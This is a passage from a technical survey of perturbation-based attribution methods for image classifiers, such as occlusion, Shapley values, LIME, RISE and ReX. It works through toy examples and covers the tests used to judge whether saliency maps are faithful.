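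|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either block suffices | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both blocks are needed | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With two blocks, the Shapley value is the average of the two middle columns. Each column distinguishes duplicated evidence from jointly necessary evidence, but averaging them removes the distinction, so an analyst who wants to know which is present should report the two numbers separately. These numbers are not enough for the blue-block picture, because showing any one block alone also leaves the score unchanged.

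*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into a common framework, compares how much computation they need. Hiding features one at a time requires one altered copy of the image per feature, while an exact Shapley value can require a score for every possible subset of features. Sixteen blocks have 65,536 subsets, few enough to score for one CIFAR-10 image. With 64 blocks, there are about 18 billion billion, so the analyst has to sample them.

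### Independent features are not enough

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate based on a single group, the one that contains all the other blocks. They say the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the hidden block are independent of those inside it, but this is false if "independent" refers to the pictures.

Suppose a program colours each of two blocks blue or grey by a separate coin toss, so their colours are independent. A classifier outputs 1 if at least one block is blue and 0 otherwise. In a picture where both are blue, greying out either one leaves the score at 1, so each block's contribution is 0. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each. If the classifier instead outputs 1 only when both blocks are blue, the contributions are 1 each and the Shapley values are still 1/2. Hiding one block at a time therefore underestimates the Shapley values for the first classifier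 and overestimates them for the second, even though the blocks' colours are independent.

For the classifier that needs only one blue block, the single-block contributions remain 0 even without the grey fill, when the analyst fills hidden blocks by tossing the coins again and averages the scores. The all-hidden picture then scores 3/4, and the Shapley values fall to 1/8 each.

Sarpong and Commey explain elsewhere in the same survey that when all features are independent, filling the hidden features from their overall distribution gives the same values as filling them in a way that fits the visible features. But independence does not guarantee that a block's contribution equals its Shapley value, because the gap between the two comes from interactions between blocks, which can arise inside the classifier even when the features are independent.

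Samek and colleagues give a more reliable condition. In their comparison, hiding features one at a time agrees with the Shapley value for linear models and for nonlinear additive models, whose score is a sum of separate functions of each feature. In an additive model, hiding a block has the same effect whatever else is visible. They don't list this agreement for deep rectifier networks, a common kind of neural network.

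For an unbiased estimate, the analyst has to draw the group at random. The analyst picks a random order, uncovers the blocks that come before block i, and measures the effect of adding block i. For a sky block in the blue-block picture, the effect is 1 in a twelfth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the estimate is very noisy. After 1,000 orders, the typical error is about 0.009, roughly a tenth of the true value of 0.083. Each order gives a measurement for all sixteen blocks, so 1,000 orders take about 15,000 passes.

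### LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE

Three widely used methods also hide random combinations of blocks and run the classifier on each altered copy of the image. They can use the same fill and score as single-block occlusion. They differ in how they draw the combinations and how they turn the scores into a map.

LIME works on regions from a segmentation program, though an analyst can use square blocks instead:

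1. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random set of regions hidden.
2. Record the score of each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are more similar to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from a constant plus one number for each visible region. The fit minimises the weighted squared errors, usually with a penalty that pushes small numbers to 0.
5. Use the fitted numbers as the map.

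KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula without the penalty. It replaces LIME's similarity weights with weights that lead to Shapley values. For n blocks, of which s are visible, the weight of a copy is

(n − 1) / (the number of groups of size s · s · (n − s))

With sixteen blocks, a copy has a weight of 0.0625 if one block is hidden and about 0.00002 if eight are. The formula must exactly match the scores for the original picture and the fully hidden one. Sarpong and Commey note that the result equals the exact Shapley value when the fit uses every possible mask. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of masks, and Samek and colleagues claim only that its explanation "retains some similarity with the original Shapley values".

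Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the fit with an average. Their program draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to visible or hidden with equal probability. It enlarges the grid until it is slightly bigger than the picture, blending the values between cells, and crops it to the picture's size at a random offset. It then multiplies the picture by this mask, which darkens some areas completely and others partly. A pixel's value in the map is the average score of the masked copies, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. They used coarse, smooth masks because switching individual pixels on and off can change the score erratically and creates far more combinations to sample.

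To compare these methods on the blue-block picture, suppose they all use the sixteen hard-edged square blocks and score all 65,536 possible copies, so there is no sampling error. Suppose also that LIME weights every copy equally and applies no penalty.

| Method | Each sky block | Each aircraft block |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one block | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.083 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.226 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.726 | 0.613 |

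If all copies are weighted equally, LIME's number for a block is the average score with the block visible minus the average score with it hidden. A sky block changes the score only if exactly five of the other eleven sky blocks are visible, which happens in 22.6% of the copies. But if the similarity weights fell so steeply that only copies with up to six hidden blocks counted, every score in the fit would be 1 and the map would be blank again.

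RISE gives blocks that have no effect the average score over all the copies, so the aircraft blocks get 0.613 instead of zero. An analyst needs to subtract this average before deciding which regions matter. A colour scale that runs from the lowest value to the highest hides this offset, because it gives the aircraft the colour for "unimportant".

The results of all three methods vary between runs because the masks are random. In the blue-block picture, the RISE formula's estimate of a block's value would typically be off by almost 0.1 with 100 masks, nearly as much as the gap between sky and aircraft, and by about 0.015 with 4,000. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The average result of their deletion test on the second network varied by only 0.0005 over three runs, but an average over many pictures can be stable even when individual maps are not.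 The researchers acknowledge that some maps are noisy, especially when objects vary in size. An analyst can measure the noise by repeating the procedure with different random seeds and reporting the spread for each block.

In the deletion test, a lower result means that the score fell faster. On ImageNet pictures, with the network for which RISE used 8,000 masks, the results were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for a sliding square. This is some evidence for hiding blocks in combination, but the comparison was uneven. LIME used 1,000 samples, and the sliding square, which was 64 pixels wide and moved in steps of 8, took 441 passes. The researchers also report only one size of square.

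In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) criticise RISE as slow and unstable. They replace its random masks with masks made from the network's own feature maps, keeping those whose gradients favour the class. This requires access to the inside of a convolutional network. They also divide each mask by its total visible area, which concentrates the map on smaller features. That suits a classifier that recognises small objects, but it builds in an assumption about where the evidence lies, which is what the map is meant to find out.

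### Shapley values on a tree of regions

Another way to reduce computation is to group the blocks. A standard program for images splits the picture in half, splits each half again, and continues towards single pixels. At each split, it averages the results with the neighbouring half fully visible and fully hidden. It skips copies in which that half is partly visible, which saves many passes. The resulting scores, called Owen values, approximate Shapley values.

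The choice of tree affects the result. In the blue-block picture, suppose the program splits the image into left and right halves, then quadrants, then columns, then single blocks. Each half gets 1/2, and each quadrant gets 1/4. In the top left quadrant, the outer column has two sky blocks (A1 and B1), while the inner column has one sky block (A2) and one aircraft block (B2). All three sky blocks are needed whenever the quadrant makes a difference, so each column gets 1/8. A1 and B1 therefore get 1/16 each, while A2 gets the full 1/8. The classifier treats these three blocks identically, so the difference comes entirely from the tree.

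*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposed a tree that follows the picture, built by merging neighbouring regions, like the tree of Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues. The method gives priority to merging pairs that together have a small range of colours, a small area and a short perimeter. It then computes Owen values from the top of the tree down, always splitting the region with the largest total value, until it reaches a fixed number of passes. The experiments used limits of 100, 500 and 1,000 passes. A limit is necessary because the computation needed to expand the whole tree roughly quadruples with each level.

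If such a tree separated the sky from the aircraft at the first split, four passes would be enough to give the sky a total of 1 and the aircraft 0. This would save many passes, but it depends on the classifier's evidence following the colours of the picture. Because the program tests large regions before their parts, it may also never split a region that contains strong evidence both for and against the class, since the two can cancel.

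Rashid and colleagues report that their method needs fewer passes than a rectangular tree to locate objects, and that participants in a 20-person study preferred its maps. Part of their evaluation measures how much the map overlaps the object's outline. For the blue-block classifier, a map that matched the aircraft's outline would be wrong. Their other tests, which add and remove regions and record the classifier's response, are more relevant to whether a map shows what the classifier uses.

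### Responsibility

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a count. It uses sets of pixels that keep the predicted label when the program masks everything else, and that contain no superfluous pixels. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does.

Applied to blocks, this definition distinguishes the cases that the Shapley value scores the same. If either of two blocks suffices, each has a responsibility of 1, and if both are needed, each has 1/2. In the blue-block picture, any six sky blocks are enough to keep the label, so each sky block has a responsibility of 1/6 and each aircraft block has 0. The classifier's threshold can therefore be read from the responsibility, but the value would still be 1/6 in a picture with only six sky blocks, where losing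 any one of them changes the label.

Computing exact responsibilities is impractical for a real picture, so their tool, ReX, approximates them by repeatedly narrowing down the regions:

1. Divide the picture into four rectangles at random positions.
2. Test the combinations of visible rectangles. There are 15 that leave something visible, and the program already has the result for the whole picture, so 14 remain.
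3. Calculate the responsibility of each rectangle from the combinations that keep the label.
4. Divide the important rectangles into four again. If the label needs two rectangles together, keep one fully visible while dividing the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
6. Repeat with new random divisions, 20 times by default, and average the maps.

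By default, ReX follows only the smallest combination of blocks that keeps the label at each stage, so a single run can miss alternatives. Repeating the process with different divisions of the image helps to recover them. In a picture of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one run gave a crude map, while more runs revealed separate peaks on either side of the person.

The narrowing relies on important pixels lying in important rectangles, which Chockler and colleagues say is the case in practice. It can fail when the evidence is spread out. If ReX happened to divide the blue-block picture into equal quadrants, any two would keep the label. All four would have a responsibility of 1/2, and the program would stop and try another division without having distinguished sky from aircraft.

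The paper's description of the algorithm also doesn't match its definition of responsibility. In the description, a rectangle's value is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. This rule gives 1/2 to each of two interchangeable rectangles and 1 to each of two that are needed together, whereas the definition gives the reverse. A worked example in the paper follows the definition, giving 1/2 to each of two rectangles that are needed together. Interpreting the size of these numbers therefore requires knowing which rule the software uses.

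Chockler and colleagues compared the methods by adding pixels in order of importance and measuring how much of the picture had to be visible for the classifier to give the original label. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, the average was 3.3% with ReX, 6.5% with LIME, 10.3% with RISE and 66.9% with KernelSHAP. ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds to make a map, and RISE took about 10. The test favours ReX, which is designed to find small sets of pixels that are sufficient for the label.

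KernelSHAP's poor result is weak evidence about Shapley values in general. The score rose about as slowly when pixels were added in KernelSHAP's order of importance as it would in a random order. Its deletion and insertion results were also almost identical, which again suggests a nearly random ranking. The researchers ran all the tools with default settings, so KernelSHAP may have had too few samples for the number of features. Chockler and colleagues instead suggest that the method isn't a natural fit for images.

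### The price of combinations

Hiding one of sixteen blocks covers 6% of the picture. RISE hides about half the picture on average, as does uncovering blocks in a random order. If each of the sixteen blocks has an even chance of being hidden, only 17 of the 65,536 possible copies of the picture have at most one hidden block. Maps made by hiding blocks in combination therefore depend mostly on pictures that look very little like photographs.

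Missingness bias is a more serious problem when many blocks are hidden at once than when one is. A Shapley value for the ResNet that Jain and colleagues tested would average in many scores from masked copies of the image that the network classified as mazes or crossword puzzles. RISE's smooth masks avoid sharp edges, but they still darken large areas. These methods are better suited to a network trained on partly hidden pictures or a transformer that can drop patches.

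The explanation also depends on how the classifier scores the fully hidden picture. If a classifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.95 for the original and 0.30 for the fully hidden picture, a plain grey square, the Shapley values add up to 0.65. The other 0.30 doesn't appear on the map. Under Chockler and colleagues' definition, if the classifier gives the fully hidden picture the same label as the original, the smallest sufficient set is empty and every pixel has a responsibility of 0. The analyst should therefore score the fully hidden picture first and publish the result next to the map.

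The other drawback is that a Shapley value is an average, so it doesn't predict the result of any one test. Anyone with the classifier can check a single-block contribution in two passes. But in the blue-block picture, a sky block has a Shapley value of 1/12, while hiding it changes the score by either 0 or 1, depending on what else is hidden.

Plotting the score against the number of hidden blocks restores some of this information. The analyst hides the sky blocks one after another in several random orders, then does the same with the aircraft blocks. For the blue-block classifier, the sky curve stays at 1 through the sixth block and drops to 0 at the seventh, while the aircraft curve never falls. Twenty orders for the sky and twenty for the aircraft take at most 320 passes. The curves show what the classifier responds to in this picture and how much of it can be hidden before the label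 changes, but only if the analyst has thought to group the blocks into sky and aircraft.

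## Testing whether a map describes the classifier correctly

Curves of the score against the number of hidden blocks are also the usual way to test whether a map is faithful, meaning that the regions with high values are the ones the classifier's score depends on. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what people expect. For example, a plausible map of a ship picture highlights the ship. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) warn in *c-Eval* that an explanation people find easy to interpret may no longer be consistent with the prediction it explains.

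### Overlap with the labelled object

Many evaluations measure how much of a map falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a correct map fails this test and a wrong map that highlights the ship passes. Overlap therefore measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the analyst already knows that the classifier relies on the object, in which case the map adds little. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, which reports several overlap measures, acknowledges that the annotated regions need not match all the evidence the classifier used.

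Overlap measures can also give conflicting results for the same maps. On VisA, a set of photographs of manufactured products with their defects outlined, the paper scored each map with a ranking measure, roughly the chance that a pixel inside the defect has a higher value than a nearby pixel outside it. It also measured the share of the map's total positive value that fell in a box around the defect. RISE scored 0.923 on the ranking measure and 0.021 on the share, while ordinary occlusion scored 0.769 and 0.237. RISE's share is probably low because it gives even irrelevant pixels positive values, which across a large picture add up to far more than the defect's.

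### Deletion and insertion in numbers

A deletion test hides the regions in order, from most to least important, and averages the classifier's scores along the way. A lower average is better. The insertion test starts from a fully hidden picture and uncovers the regions in the same order, so a higher average is better. Both tests use only the order of the regions, not the size of their values.

In this example, a picture is divided into four blocks that show an aeroplane's tail, its wing, its nose and some sky. An invented "additive" classifier gives a score of 0.10 when all four blocks are hidden. A visible tail adds 0.50, the wing 0.25, the nose 0.05 and the sky nothing. An "either" classifier gives 0.90 if the tail or the wing is visible and 0.10 otherwise.

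| Classifier | Order of importance | Scores as blocks are hidden | Deletion | Scores as blocks are uncovered | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Tail, wing, nose, sky | 0.90, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Additive | Nose, wing, tail, sky | 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.40, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Either | Tail, wing, nose, sky | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.74 |
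| Either | Tail, nose, sky, wing | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.74 |

These results mean little without comparison to a random order, which averages 0.50 on both tests for the additive classifier and 0.63 for the "either" classifier. For the additive classifier, the deletion and insertion results always add up to 1, so the insertion test adds no information. For the "either" classifier, the two tests can contradict each other. The order tail, nose, sky, wing has the best possible insertion result and the worst possible deletion result. Single-block occlusion could easily produce that order, because its map of this classifier is 0 everywhere and the order depends on how the software breaks ties.

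### When the test repeats the map

If a deletion test uses the same blocks, fill and score as a single-block occlusion map, its first step repeats a pass that the analyst already ran to compute the map. No other ranking can lower the score more at that step, because the map's top-ranked block is the one whose occlusion lowered the score most.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examines a test called "faithfulness", which hides pixels one at a time and correlates the drops in the classifier's score with the map's values. This test is completely circular for an occlusion map made with one-pixel blocks and the same fill. It would compute the same numbers again, so the correlation would be 1 even if the classifier were only reacting to the grey fill. A test with a different fill could expose that problem.

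Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much such choices matter. They ranked several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet pictures using 40 versions of the deletion test, which combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two networks. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the methods. Hiding the least important regions first produced 23 different rankings. They point out that someone who wanted to promote a particular method could choose the version in which it did best.

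They traced much of the disagreement to how quickly the score falls when regions disappear in random order. If a fill disrupts the classifier so badly that the random average is only 0.2, even a perfect map can lower the deletion result by at most 0.2. Hiding the least important regions first leaves 0.8 of room for improvement. A gentler fill reverses the situation. They therefore combine the two directions:

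symmetric relevance gain = average score with the least important regions hidden first − average score with the most important hidden first

A random order scores 0 on average. With a single fill, hiding the least important regions first produces the same pictures as the insertion test in reverse, so this measure equals the insertion result minus the deletion result. For the four rows of the aeroplane table, it is 0.34, −0.02, 0.32 and 0. The measure reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 versions from 17 and 23 to 7, and those 7 differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

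The researchers also tested the circularity directly by making Shapley maps with one fill and testing them with another. When the test filled regions from the surrounding pixels, maps made with that fill scored 0.47 and maps made with the mean colour scored 0.40. The matching fill scored highest for three of the four test fills, and for the fourth, the best mismatched fill led by only 0.0015. Using the same fill is an advantage, but the Shapley maps made with the mean colour still scored higher than maps made by hiding one region at a time with the matching fill, which scored 0.33.

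The gap between 0.47 and 0.33 is evidence for hiding blocks in combination, although the test favours that approach because the test also hides many regions at once. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network's layers, scored 0.35 and needs only one backward pass. On this measure, single-block occlusion was no better than this much faster method, which does, however, require access to the network's internals.

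### Retraining after removal

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies as one of the deletion test's most serious flaws that it mixes the loss of evidence with the disturbance caused by the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by training a new network on the altered pictures, so that it would be used to the fill. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

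1. Make a map for every picture in the data set.
2. Replace a fixed share of the most important pixels in each picture with the fill.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered pictures, and measure its accuracy. Repeat the training five times to average out chance differences.
4. Do the same for larger shares. A sharper fall in accuracy means a better attribution method.

The new network trained in ROAR may rely on different features from the original classifier. Suppose the original classifier recognises birds by their beaks. A faithful map marks the beaks, so they are removed from the altered pictures. The new network learns to recognise feathers instead, its accuracy stays high, and the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR therefore measures how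 much information about the label remains in the altered pictures, which may not show what the original classifier used. As Tomsett and colleagues note, it also evaluates a method over a whole data set and can't assess the map of a single picture.

The test can also fail because the position of the fill reveals the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the fill covers the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The new network can learn the answer from the position of the fill, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

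The mask, a black-and-white pattern showing which pixels an attribution method selected, can reveal a picture's class even without the image content. Researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone. For one method, its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures and 10% for guessing. A network trained on pictures in which a constant fill replaces some pixels can exploit this, because the mask is easy to recover from such pictures. A small network trained to spot the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes.

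Their remedy, Noisy Linear Imputation, fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. This fill makes the mask harder to recover. It also made the tests much more consistent, raising the correlation between the ranking from hiding the most important pixels first and the ranking from hiding the least important first from −0.01 with a constant fill to 0.61.

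The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. The researchers therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. Because ROAD tests the original network, it also avoids the objection that a retrained network is a different model.

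These experiments used eight gradient-based methods, whose masks consist of fine patterns of pixels. Block masks are coarser but can still reveal the class, because there are 12,870 ways to hide eight blocks out of sixteen, far more than are needed to encode ten classes. The new fill may also be easier to spot in a solid 8-by-8-pixel block than in scattered pixels, because the middle of the block is several pixels from any original content. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are also biased towards blurry maps. An analyst who averages overlapping windows might therefore improve an occlusion map's result just by smoothing it.

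### How consistently such tests rank methods

Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the tests agree with one another and whether their results are consistent across pictures. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and a convolutional network with 86% accuracy on that dataset. They compared four attribution methods, none of them occlusion, and an edge detector that never runs the classifier. Their deletion tests replaced up to 100 single pixels with either the mean colour or random colours.

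The best-scoring method depended on the colour used to fill the hidden pixels. When the most important pixels were hidden first, a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient scored best with the mean colour, and a version of SHAP scored best with random colours. Hiding the least important pixels first roughly reversed the ranking and put the edge detector among the best. The researchers suggest that the edge detector gives low importance to large areas of even colour, which lose little information when filled with the mean colour. A map can therefore do well in this test without depending on the classifier.

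To measure agreement between pictures, they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement between rankings) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every picture gives the same ranking of the methods, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than they would be by chance. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any of the tests was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked in a similar place for most pictures. The averages over 10,000 pictures were very precise, but they were little help in predicting which method would have the best map for the next picture.

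The study covers one network and single-pixel deletions, and the researchers present it as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. They recommend that analysts run the same checks on their own data. If the alpha is low, a method's better average score in a published comparison is a poor reason to trust its map of a particular picture.

### Scores for occlusion in a 2026 benchmark

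*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* compared occlusion with eleven other perturbation methods and its own method, WaFR, which combines random masks with a search from large regions to small ones. The first three columns below show results for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The correlation column compares the map's values for random sets of patches with the drops caused by hiding those patches. The last column comes from a separate test with grids of four pictures.

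| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation | Share in the correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 | 0.352 | −0.050 | 0.250 |
| Bright spot in the centre | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.184 | 0.250 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.310 | 0.655 |
| RISE | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.382 | 0.280 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.397 | 0.846 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.494 | 0.748 |
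| WaFR | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.537 | 0.905 |

Occlusion did worse than a random map on deletion but far better on insertion. Redundant evidence could cause this, as with the "either" classifier, but so could the shape of the deleted area. A random map scatters the deleted pixels over the whole picture, which disturbs a network quickly, while an occlusion map removes compact areas and leaves the rest intact. The central spot also removes a compact area, and it scored almost the same as occlusion on deletion. A random order of whole blocks would be a fairer baseline for a block map.

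The central spot uses neither the picture nor the classifier, yet it accounts for about three-quarters of occlusion's lead over the random map in the insertion test, presumably because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Vu and colleagues give a similar example, using a test that keeps the explanation's pixels fixed and finds the smallest change elsewhere that alters the predicted class, so a larger value is better. For one picture of a dog, LIME's explanation scored 0.630 and a plain square in the centre scored 0.615.

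Square occlusion did poorly on CIFAR-10 too. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also kept only the regions that each method had marked as important and hid the rest. The predicted class changed in 48% of pictures for VGG-16 and 47% for ResNet18 with square occlusion's regions, compared with 25% and 30% with LIME's. Differences in the area kept may account for part of this gap.

### Pictures and networks with a known answer

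The grid test in the table's last column places four photographs of different classes in a square and measures how much of the map's positive value falls in the photograph of the class being explained. A quarter would fall there by chance, and a central spot has no advantage. Occlusion's 0.655 is well above chance but below the scores of several other methods. RISE's 0.280 again probably reflects the positive value it gives to every pixel. The test does not measure whether the positive value falls on the right part of the photograph.

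The same paper also trained small networks to detect a checkerboard among squares with other patterns, so the location of the evidence was known. It gave each method about as many passes as WaFR used. In pictures 512 pixels wide, the highest point of the occlusion map was on the checkerboard about 47% of the time. This dropped to about 27% at 1,024 pixels and about 1% at 8,192 pixels. Much of the decline comes from the map's coarse resolution. With about 195 passes, each block in the largest pictures would be nearly 600 pixels wide, while the checkerboards were at most 256. The test chose at random among pixels tied for the highest value, so the chosen pixel could lie outside the checkerboard even when the map highlighted the correct block.

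BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, offer a known answer for photographs. A BagNet computes class scores for each small patch of the picture separately and averages them, so the analyst can read each patch's evidence directly from the network. For a CIFAR-sized version with patches of 9 by 9 pixels at every position, there are 576 patches, and

contribution of a block to the logit = (1/576) × the sum, over all patches that touch the block, of (patch logit before hiding − patch logit after)

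An 8-by-8 block away from the edges touches 256 of the patches. Two blocks with a third between them share no patch, so their interaction in logits is exactly 0. A BagNet therefore can't have the redundancy between distant regions that makes occlusion maps go blank. If an occlusion map disagrees with the patch evidence, the likely cause is the fill or a coding error. Agreement doesn't show that the method would work on an ordinary network.

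Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) made *FunnyBirds*, a data set of computer-generated birds with removable parts. The program can draw a bird without its beak instead of covering the beak with grey. Comparing the classifier's output with and without the beak then gives the beak's effect without any fill or visible hole. This is a good test of whether a fill distorts a map. But if the test removes only one part at a time, it misses redundant evidence just as occlusion does, so an occlusion map could match the supposedly correct answer even though both are wrong.

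To test for redundancy, the analyst can write a classifier with a known rule, such as the blue-block classifier, and run the map-making code on it, which takes seconds. Single-block occlusion returns a blank map, which is a failure of the method rather than the code.

### Randomised weights

Tomsett and colleagues modelled their study on *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues that proposed a simpler check. The analyst replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time from the output backwards, and remakes the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't describe anything the network learned. An edge detector fails this check completely, because its maps don't depend on the weights.

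An occlusion map should change when the network's weights are randomized, since every value in it comes from running the network. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that the map is right. Any similarity between the two maps is more informative. A network with random weights still responds to changes in its input, and covering bright sky with a black square changes the input more than covering a dark fuselage. If the trained and random networks rank the blocks in much the same order, the map may mostly show how strongly each block contrasts with the fill.

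The analyst should compare the contribution values as well as the maps. A randomised network may give all ten classes similar probabilities whatever the input, so its contributions can be tiny, and automatic colour scaling would hide how small they are.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) test occlusion and four other methods on satellite and aerial pictures. They use five kinds of test: randomisation, faithfulness, robustness, localisation and complexity.

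### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for four checks, in addition to maps at several block sizes and with several fills. For a CIFAR-10 picture with sixteen blocks, the four checks together take fewer than 400 forward passes, including those for twenty random block orders used as a comparison.

| Check | What failure shows |
|---|---|
| Make the map again with randomised weights, and compare both the ranking and the size of the contributions. | If they are similar, the map mostly reflects the picture and the fill, not what the classifier learned. |
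| Run deletion and insertion tests with a fill that the map did not use. Compare the results with random orders of the same blocks and with a central spot. | If the map does no better, its ranking depends on its own fill, or is no more informative than a guess. |
| Hide all the blocks with contributions near 0 at once, using at least two fills. | If the score falls with every fill, the map has missed evidence that several blocks share. |
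| Run the same code on a classifier with a known rule, including one with redundant evidence. | If the map misses the evidence, the code is wrong or the method can't detect evidence of that kind. |

The list omits overlap with the labelled object because that check can accept wrong maps and reject correct ones. Before rejecting a map for a poor deletion result, the reviewer should also ask whether the test can distinguish the classifier's own map from another network's. The test could not do so for the ResNet that Jain and colleagues tested with black squares.

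## How little of a CIFAR-10 image a classifier needs

Tests of ReX showed that a classifier often gives an image the same label it gives the full image while much of it is still hidden. A single-block map can't show this, because it is made by hiding only one block at a time.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

As with the Shapley value, v(S) is the score when only the blocks in S are visible. The threshold τ is a chosen score, such as a probability of 0.99.

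- A set of blocks S is sufficient if v(S) ≥ τ.
- A block B is necessary, given the rest of the picture, if v(all blocks except B) < τ.

A single-block map measures how necessary each block is by showing how far the score falls when only that block is hidden. Suppose that uncovering more of a picture never lowers the score. If the picture without block B scores below the threshold, so does every smaller part of the picture without B, and every sufficient subset must contain B. Under this assumption, a single-block map identifies only the blocks that all sufficient subsets share.

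For example, a hypothetical classifier gives "truck" a score of 1 if the cab and at least one of two wheels are visible, and 0 otherwise. The smallest sufficient subsets are the cab with the front wheel and the cab with the rear wheel. The map gives the cab a value of 1 and both wheels 0. The cab alone scores 0, so the classifier also needs a wheel, but the map doesn't show this. If a picture has two sufficient subsets with no block in common, no block is necessary and the map can be blank, as it was for the blue-block classifier.

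Finding a small sufficient subset requires a search, and there are about 6 × 10^86 ways to choose 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding the smallest sufficient subset for a neural network with a fixed fill is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical methods find a subset that is small but not necessarily the smallest.

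### Backward selection

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for sufficient subsets of single pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures. They used three convolutional networks: ResNet20, with 0.27 million weights, ResNet18, with 11.2 million, and VGG16, with 14.7 million. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the whole picture. Replace each pixel in turn with the data set's mean colour, and record the probability of the class that the network predicted for the original.
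2. Permanently hide the pixel whose loss leaves that probability highest.
3. Repeat with the remaining pixels until none is left, and note the order.
4. Uncover the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the probability reaches 0.99.

For one picture, the first three steps take 524,800 passes. The pixels uncovered in the last step are a sufficient input subset. For test pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, these subsets averaged only 22 to 26 pixels, depending on the network.

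In a second experiment, Carter and colleagues kept a fixed share of each picture, the last 5% of pixels in the hiding order (about 51 pixels), and measured accuracy over the whole test set. They also trained new networks on these reduced pictures.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
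| Full | Random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The original networks were on average 0.012 to 0.035 more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures. Uncovering more of a picture can therefore lower the score, so the link between necessity and sufficiency is only approximate for real networks.

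The subsets transferred poorly to other networks trained on full pictures. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. Accuracy on those same subsets was 25.8% for a second ResNet18 trained the same way from different starting weights, 29.2% for ResNet20 and 27.5% for VGG16.

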